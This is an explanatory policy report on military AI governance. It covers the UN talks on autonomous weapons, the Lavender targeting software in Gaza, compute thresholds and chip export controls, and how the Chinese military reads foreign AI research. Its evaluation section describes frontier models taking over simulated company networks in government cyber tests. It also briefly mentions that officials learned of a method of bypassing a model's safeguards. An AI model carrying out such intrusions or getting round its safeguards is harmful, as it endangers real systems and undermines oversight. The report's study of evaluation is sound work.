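The experts later made more progress. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports a debate in September 2025 over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines the American "judgment" with the campaigners' "control", and "context-appropriate" serves the same purpose as the Pentagon's "appropriate". Like the shared objects at the Berkeley museum, the phrase lets each side read its own position into the text.

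The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person only sets the type of target in advance.

In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the draft. By August 2026, over 70 were, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed. They had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding.

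Campaigners have won most governments' support for negotiating a rule, but states have not yet agreed on one. At the review conference in November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start treaty negotiations failed. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome, pointing out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN committee the month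 before.

### Which weapons the definitions would cover

Besides the Phalanx, Just Security gives three examples that can serve as test cases. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives into them without further instructions. The V2U, a Russian drone, can reportedly choose and attack targets by itself even when jamming has cut its radio link. In earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a human pilot selects the target and hands over control for the final dive.

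| Text | What it asks of people | Which weapons it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | "Meaningful human control" over individual attacks | Rules out the V2U as described; allows the Switchblade; the Harpy depends on how narrowly its users limit the area and time of its search |
| US directive, 2012 and 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Covers all four and bans none; only the Harpy and V2U would need senior review |
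| China, 2018 | Nothing, unless a weapon has all five traits | None of the four |
| UN principles, 2019 | "Human responsibility" for decisions on use | Cover autonomous weapons generally and ban none |
| US-led declaration, November 2023 | "Appropriate care" | Covers all military AI and bans none |
| UN draft, 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Describes the Harpy, the V2U and the Phalanx in automatic mode as autonomous, but not the Switchblade |

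Some weapons can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous without any change to the hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. That makes the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which depends on how users intend a weapon to work. Inspecting a captured drone would not reveal whether its owner had required an operator to approve attacks. There is similar uncertainty about the Turkish Kargu-2, which a 2021 UN report linked to possible autonomous attacks in Libya, an account its manufacturer disputes.

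### Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published *Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described software, also called Lavender, that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software gave almost everyone in the territory a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely their data matched those of known members. People with high scores became potential targets, and as many as 37,000 were listed at one point.

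The officers said that in the early weeks of the war the army checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then gave sweeping approval to use the list. Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name or ask why the software had chosen it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man, and that people often served as a "rubber stamp".

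At that speed, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and a team of ten could do it in less than three working days. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone listed. The true figure could be higher. Fortune (2024) notes that the data behind the software included some civil defence workers, so even a "correct" match might not have been a fighter.

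Checking a target's sex would have caught few of these errors. Suppose 100 names in every 1,000 are wrong, and 20 of those belong to women. The check removes those 20, leaving 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. To find the other 80, an officer would have needed information the software had not already used, and time to read it.

The army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army also described the data as advisory and said that humans made the key decisions. Nover observed in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army had not denied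 that Lavender existed.

The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account. But six people described the practice in detail, and the army did not publish records that would show how long its analysts spent on each name. In both accounts, software helped produce potential targets and people approved them. The accounts differ on what those people did before approving the targets.

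None of the texts in the table was binding on Israel's use of Lavender, but each can be a standard for judging that use.

| Text | If the officers are right | If the army is right |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Failed: too little time and no independent information | Possibly met, depending on how good the analysts' checks were |
| US directive, 2023 | Probably does not apply to a database | The same |
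| China, 2018 | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| UN principles, 2019 | Responsibility remained with people; compliance with the law is doubtful | Met |
| US-led declaration, November 2023 | Applies, and "appropriate care" looks hard to claim | Probably met |
| UN draft, 2025 | Outside its description of an autonomous weapon | Outside it |

Lavender easily passes the human-in-the-loop test, because an officer approved each name and aircrews dropped the bombs. The American directive applies only to weapons. If the Pentagon counted such software as part of a weapon, the weapon would still be only semi-autonomous and would not need senior review, because the directive allows software to find and prioritise targets as long as an operator chooses among them. The directive would, however, require data sources that the people using the weapon can understand and audit, and in the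 practice the officers described, nobody used any such ability.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close part of this gap by bringing programs like Lavender into the debate, but a 20-second approval would still count as human intervention under the UN draft's description. A definition also needs some standard for the quality of the approval, and only Article 36, in its demand, tries to provide one.

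### The case for looser wording

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to Reuters (2026). Commanders must already distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Supporters of a treaty reply that these duties fall on people and states rather than machines, so it may be unclear who broke the law when a machine chose the target. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, finds that coalition partners use different phrases for human involvement but base them all on the same law.

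Lavender gives both sides some support. If the officers are right, approving a strike after checking only the person's sex was very probably already unlawful, even without a new treaty. But existing law does not specify how long a check should take or what an officer must look at, and investigators would have to reconstruct thousands of 20-second decisions afterwards. A rule requiring a second source for each name would be easier to follow and enforce.

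The right amount of human involvement does vary, which is another argument for flexibility. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second that appears over the horizon 27 kilometres away reaches the ship in 30 seconds. If several arrive together, an officer cannot approve each shot. A rule strict enough to prevent careless use of a target list could leave the crew defenceless if it also applied to the Phalanx. This is a good reason to write different rules for missile defence and for attacks on people, as the Red Cross has in effect proposed, but a weaker reason to set no minimum level of human involvement for either.

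War on the Rocks objects to the word "loop" because it implies constant supervision, which even conventional weapons lack. A gunner, for example, cannot recall a shell after firing it. In a Pacific war, jamming might also cut the link to a drone soon after launch, so the important human judgment would have to come earlier. Moyes's version of meaningful control allows for this, because it lets a commander limit in advance where and for how long a weapon may search. The two sides are closer on this point than their terms suggest, and the combined phrase in the UN draft reflects that.

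States remain divided over whether a rule should set a minimum that binds everybody. A government that accepts such a rule has to trust its enemies to follow it too, and for weapons like the Altius a violation may leave no trace. Compliance is easier to check for target lists, because an army can record which sources its analysts opened and for how long. The states that endorsed the American declaration have already agreed to train their personnel against automation bias, but training will not help an analyst who has only 20 seconds to review a target and no other information to check it against.

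## How compute thresholds and capability tests became policy instruments

AI researchers proposed using computing power, which is relatively easy to measure, to decide which models governments should examine. European and American officials wrote compute thresholds into their rules in 2023 and 2024, while Washington was also restricting China's access to computing power to hold the country back. By 2026 officials were acting on direct tests of what a model could do, especially in hacking.

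### Counting operations

To train a language model, a developer has it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The model's average error is called its loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls by roughly 11 percent for every tenfold increase in computation. Such patterns, called scaling laws, let a developer estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it.

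The usual estimate of training computation, or "compute", is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

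6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A training run can exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and still fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order. One such run would keep 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips busy at full speed for more than nine weeks, based on the figure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) of 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per chip per week. At the prices the paper assumes for renting newer chips, the run would cost about $25 million.

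### What researchers wanted to use it for

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the broadest case for governing AI through compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects. A few companies control key steps in making them, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. A government could therefore find out who is training large models, steer resources towards useful projects, and stop reckless ones.

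Sastry and colleagues also warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to review the list of controlled technologies periodically. They noted that compute rules would miss dangerous systems that are small and specialised, and gave military AI as an example.

Heim and Koessler proposed using a threshold more narrowly, as an "initial filter". A company that crosses it has to notify a regulator and test its model, and the test results determine which safeguards it needs. They did not want compute to determine the safeguards because it is a crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.8³, or about 0.5.

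Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considered even this too optimistic. She called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and noted that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. She also showed that small models increasingly beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about four times as much text. By the 6ND formula, Falcon used only about five times as much compute, though this still supports Hooker's point.

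Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. A regulator can calculate compute before training begins, and a developer that uses less compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both wanted the threshold to be updated and combined with other measures. Hooker wanted it to move each year with the models on the market and to be paired with other measures of performance.

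A fixed line becomes too broad and too narrow at the same time. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate developers go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed the European line by the end of 2028 and 81 the American one. Meanwhile, models below the line get better:

- Users can spend more computation when they run a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it.
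- Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. They can also fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).
- Improvements after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, by estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. With even the smallest of these gains, the 400-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is past the American line.

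*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes such weaknesses but explains that lawmakers keep using thresholds because these are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

### The American order and the European law

Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed the filter idea fairly closely. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of their red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, which went some way towards covering small, specialised models. No model in use in mid-2024 had crossed the main threshold, so the order was about future systems.

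The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law of September 2025 uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to define a frontier model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat compute as a sign of risk even where no statute sets a threshold.

In the EU, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended. But the law excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an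 army can use a model in ways the regulator doesn't see.

### Chips and the rivalry with China

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, more than a year before Sastry and colleagues published their paper. The paper cites export controls as an existing government practice. In this case, the researchers built partly on earlier policy.

The 2022 rule was based on a chip's speed, not on how much computation anyone does with it. It covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and whose speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, reached 4,800. The A100 needed a licence because it reached 600 gigabytes per second and scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chip to China as the A800. In October 2023 the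 Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the data-rate test.

Officials justified the controls by citing Chinese weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the month before that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. None of this concerned AI systems that fail or escape control. A chip ban may reduce the number of places where someone could train a dangerous model, but it does not let regulators inspect models.

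The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined the two aims. It gave 18 allies nearly free access to American chips, set quotas for most other countries and kept China shut out. It also required a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials feared that such models would strengthen rival armies and, as a safety matter, that they could help terrorists build weapons. Heim and Koessler had wanted a compute threshold to identify models for examination, but the rule used one to restrict exports.

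| Measure | What triggers it | Safety aim | Aim of holding back a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–25) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biology | Learn about risky models and their test results | Minor: protect models from theft |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | None |
| Chip controls (from 2022) | The chip's speed and destination | Minor: fewer places can train the largest models | Main aim |
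| Diffusion Rule (January–May 2025) | Chip exports, and closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals | Keep the largest training runs in America and allied countries |

Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying that it burdened them and insulted countries in the second tier. The administration also changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed them that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share. These payments do not reduce the chips' military usefulness, so the sales make more sense if winning the AI race means gaining market share, as it did for David Sacks.

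In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licences case by case. But permission to sell has not led to large sales. Beijing had already discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 sales forecast.

### Whether the chip controls worked

The controls made advanced chips scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But smugglers also evaded the controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, a wide range that reflects how little is known about the scale of the smuggling.

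DeepSeek stayed close to the leading developers despite the scarcity of chips. The company reported training V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model that most alarmed Washington was therefore well below both the European and American thresholds.

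Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some indirect evidence about the gap. Its 2025 cyber evaluations found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. Later tests found a smaller gap, but they did not cover the jump in ability that came in spring 2026. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, but these results can't show how well the controls worked, because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips. The controls seem to have raised costs and probably caused some delay, without stopping Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier.

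### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests directly whether a model could help cause serious harm, rather than using training compute as a proxy. Such demonstrations can impress officials more than a compute figure. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of test tubes to a White House briefing. According to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), the tubes held ingredients that could start a deadly pandemic if assembled correctly. Casagrande said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe and suggested suitable weather and targets.

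Biden's order, which set a lower threshold for biological models, came the same year, but the briefing alone does not establish that it led to the order. Casagrande's tubes also did not show how much a chatbot would help someone without his training, since assembling the ingredients is the hard part. AISI has since reported that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. That is stronger evidence about the models' knowledge, but not about whether a beginner could carry out the work.

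Hersman and Nelson object that companies focus on a lone attacker using a virus. Making sarin, a nerve agent, takes different technical steps from making a virus, so a model that does poorly on a virus test may still help someone make sarin. They want separate tests for chemical weapons and explosives, and more attention to states and terrorist groups. Companies cannot design all of these tests alone because they lack classified intelligence about who is trying to build which weapons.

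Cyber tests come closer to the real activity, since the model itself can attack a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test the institute built called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a simulated company network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

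| Model | Complete takeovers of "The Last Ones" | When AISI reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | None; 16 of 32 steps on average | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10; 22 of 32 steps on average | April 2026 |
| A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |

Each version of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts overall, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine about 18 percent of the time. Other results make chance less likely. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also took over "Cooling Tower", a second network that no model had taken over before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

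The simulated networks had no defenders, and the tests did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones. In September the private evaluator Irregular tested a newer model, from OpenAI, against some harder targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a meaningful risk to real systems, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

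### What governments did with the results

AISI presented its April result as a warning and advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep logs. British officials also saw the models as a tool for defence. According to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, its cyber coordination centre tried out frontier models in its own defences, citing AISI's evaluations. In a similar two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test copy of its own research platform. They helped find a fault in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

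The same abilities made officials in Washington want both to restrict Mythos Preview and to use it. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access and in April proposed adding about 70 more. The White House opposed this on security grounds. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, some officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use. The report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, officials weighed the model's danger and their own need for it in a single decision.

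The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, already had access to Mythos. The Energy and Treasury departments wanted to use the model to look for weaknesses in the electricity grid and the financial system. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*, which draws on reporting by Axios and Bloomberg, quotes one official who accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win over agencies. The Pentagon had barred the company in a dispute over Anthropic's usage policy, yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had access. In June, agency technology chiefs still did not know how they were supposed to obtain or use the model, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated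 agency Mythos adoption*.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers. The department's letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a method of bypassing protections. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, said the order meant that AI developers might now have to check their users' nationality.

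Nationality is an odd criterion if the worry is that somebody could get around a model's safeguards, since an American criminal could do that too. It better fits the aim of keeping a capability from other countries. Export law may also have been the quickest power available, and it applies by nationality. But the order also covered citizens of allied countries and didn't cover OpenAI's models, although GPT-5.5 had performed about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview in cyber attack tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI had concluded that these abilities came from general progress in AI rather than from one unusual model. Restricting one company could therefore delay their spread only briefly.

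Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore the model for selected government organisations. Other customers had to wait until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

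Heim and Koessler had proposed a fixed sequence in which a company crosses a known threshold, tests its model and adopts safeguards that match the results. In June 2026 there was no federal threshold, and a company that received an unexplained letter could not tell which test result had prompted it or what would remedy the problem. The settlement partly addressed this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for assessing the security of AI models.

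## How the Chinese military reads AI research from abroad

Chinese officers kept reading American research despite American chip controls. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, drew many of their early ideas about AI from a board game and from Pentagon programmes. American analysts then translated their writing, and some readers in Washington took it as evidence of a Chinese plan.

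### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown's CSET. Mechanisation gives an army tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them through networks and sensors. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) adds AI. An artillery regiment might get self-propelled guns in the first phase and receive target coordinates from a drone in the second. In the third, software would suggest which gun should fire at which target.

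Chinese military scholars were writing about intelligentized warfare before it became policy. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an influential study for the Center for a New American Security by Elsa Kania, an American analyst who reads Chinese, reports that Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, published a book on the subject in the early 2000s. In October 2017 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*. In the same speech he asked the PLA to achieve basic mechanisation, the first phase, by 2020, so it had not yet finished that phase.

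China's 2019 defence white paper forecast that war would become intelligentized. War on the Rocks compares this with the 2002 white paper, whose similar forecast about informatization set off a vigorous debate among Chinese military writers about what it meant. The 2019 forecast likewise gave the PLA a direction but no detailed doctrine. Kania (2021) later wrote that "intelligentization" is hard to define precisely and that PLA authors use the term somewhat inconsistently.

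Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI will bring a new kind of war. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), civilian specialists in international relations, argued in a Peking University journal that current AI is a tool for processing data by explicit rules. They expected it to make networked forces faster and cheaper, but thought war would remain informatized. They also thought AI would strengthen conventional deterrence without upsetting the nuclear balance.

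### What Chinese officers learned from AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In May 2017, it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none in China. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so AlphaGo used one neural network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It improved by playing against itself.

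The PLA's leading academies sent people to a workshop on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and the journal *China Military Science* published a summary. Kania argued in Lawfare that PLA strategists saw AlphaGo's success as a turning point because it showed that a machine could exercise something like judgement in a complex contest, and so might one day help to command an army. Two writers said in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, that "Go and warfare are quite similar", comparing the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

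The comparison omits three things that made AlphaGo possible:

- **Fixed rules.** A Go stone cannot run out of fuel or change sides, and everybody agrees who has won.
- **Full information.** Both players see the whole board, whereas a commander has to guess where the enemy is and may be looking at decoys.
- **Unlimited practice.** AlphaGo Zero, a later version, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979. It can run simulations, but a program trained in one learns to win the simulation, including any mistakes its designers made about the enemy.

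Lee's only win came in the fourth game, when his 78th move was so unusual that AlphaGo misjudged the position. By DeepMind's account, the program's evaluation did not reflect the trouble it was in until about move 87. A commander relying on such a program would have received confident but bad advice in the meantime.

Some Chinese authors soon urged caution. In September 2017 two of them wrote in the military press that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose uses that met actual military needs. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao et al., 2023), a Chinese review of research on AI for war games, lists ways war games differ from Go. In war games, the sides are unequal, chance plays a more realistic part, and decisions carry high risks.

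Two months after AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, China's government published the New Generation AI Development Plan, whose goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 worried American officials. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for the AI industry. The military uses it listed included support for commanders' decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. AlphaGo may have made the plan more urgent but was not its origin. The head of the search company Baidu had been lobbying for a national "China Brain" project since 2015, and the government had included intelligent manufacturing and robotics in an industrial plan the same year.

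### The battlefield singularity

Futurists use "singularity" for the point at which self-improving machines change the world faster than people can follow, an idea close to Good's intelligence explosion. A "battlefield singularity" is the point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought. Suppose two armies have software that can find a target and assign a weapon in two seconds, and an officer takes 30 seconds to approve each shot. The army that drops the approval can shoot first, so each army has a reason to drop it. People would still set the goals and limits in advance, but they would move from approving each shot ("in the loop") to supervising the system ("on the loop").

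This version of the singularity does not require superintelligence, since the Phalanx gun can already react faster than its crew. The bolder claim is that entire campaigns, like missile defence, could move too fast for people to keep up. But much of war consists of moving supplies, waiting and deciding what to fight for, and faster software would not necessarily speed these up.

Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", but where she explains it, the only source in her notes is an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Chen published it on the military's news website on 18 March 2016, three days after the Lee match ended. Kania cites two other authors on a related but broader point, the challenges that AI poses for military command. She took her title from Chen's idea, which gave one author's speculation great prominence.

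In the study itself, Kania wrote that the PLA had no formal AI strategy, was still at the stage of "speculation and experimentation", and was unlikely to adopt full autonomy soon. Shephard Media's *China’s AI revolution threatens US* nevertheless introduced her study as a warning about an AI superpower that could "effectively destroy the American military by 2030". The year 2030 came from the Chinese government's AI plan, and Kania had not predicted that any military would be destroyed.

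The phrase also spread among specialists. A US Air Force research institute reproduced Kania's summary on its website, and NIDS (2022), the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, cited her study. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to her study, later used "singularity" for combat too fast for people to keep up with, in a part of his book excerpted as *Hyperwar*. An American or Japanese officer could therefore meet the idea in several places without realising how few Chinese authors it came from.

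### How each side reads the other

Chinese military writers relied just as heavily on American sources. They followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort to regain a technological lead partly through AI, and copied its distinction between people "in the loop" and "on the loop". In a 2016 lecture, Hu Xiaofeng, a PLA general and war-gaming expert, analysed Deep Green, a DARPA programme intended to produce software that would generate possible plans for a commander and predict their results. Kania wrote that the PLA could achieve a comparable capability in the foreseeable future, but did not say whether Deep Green had ever worked as intended.

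The ideas of another Chinese military writer, Li Minghai, show how such claims travel:

1. The Pentagon presented the Third Offset as a way to strengthen deterrence.
2. Li, writing for the news site Huanqiu, described it as an attempt to set the winning rules of the next war, and urged the PLA to overtake the United States.
3. The Jamestown Foundation's *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* judged that articles by Li "appear to represent a nascent effort" to develop doctrine on AI and game theory.
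4. An Indian research centre repeated that judgement almost word for word in CCAS's *China-PLA*.

In August 2019, a journal of Taiwan's defence ministry translated another Jamestown article on these concepts back into Chinese. Jamestown had hedged its judgement and the Indian centre credited Jamestown, so neither misled anybody. But a reader who found both publications might mistake one assessment for two independent ones.

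Such texts also reach policymakers. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), published by the American research organisation CNA, surveyed 52 Chinese articles. The analyst Jacob Stokes cited CNA's work and US Air Force translations in his February 2024 testimony to the US–China commission, published as *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. Nine months later the commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI. His testimony may not have influenced that proposal, which drew on many other sources and arguments.

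Translators can make a text sound more alarming, or less, without making an outright mistake. Besides *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, several terms cause trouble:

| Chinese term | Possible translations | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| *zhinenghua* | "intelligentized" or "smart" | The first sounds like a doctrine, the second like a household appliance |
| *wandao chaoche* | "change paradigms" or "overtake on a bend" | Only the second keeps the image of a race |
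| *shashoujian* | "trump card" or "assassin's mace" | The second makes a common idiom for a winning move sound sinister |
| *tongyong rengong zhineng* | "general-purpose AI" or "AGI" | The first can describe today's chatbots, the second usually means a future system |

Publishers can mislead readers too. In 1999 two PLA colonels published a book whose title means roughly "warfare beyond limits". An American edition added the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America", which presented the officers' opinions as a state plan.

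Where an article appears also affects how authoritative it is. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily* printed an essay on AGI and war, and an AI-assisted English translation appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. According to the translator's notes in *PLA Daily Translation: Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the essay ran on page 7, in a column that had run more than 70 instalments by April 2023. The newspaper's editors check that articles fit military and party positions, so the essay is an acceptable opinion but far from an order.

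Both governments have reason to take each other's ambitions seriously, because armed forces sometimes build what their theorists describe. Those ambitions justify research and defensive planning, but they do not by themselves justify claiming that the other side already has the weapon.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

Technical papers and purchasing notices are better evidence than forecasts because they concern particular software. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Some worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that the researchers had fine-tuned Meta's open Llama model with 100,000 military dialogue records. They built the chatbot for intelligence work and hoped to explore uses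 in strategic planning and command decisions later.

The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. It is also unclear which model ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B, which fits that date.

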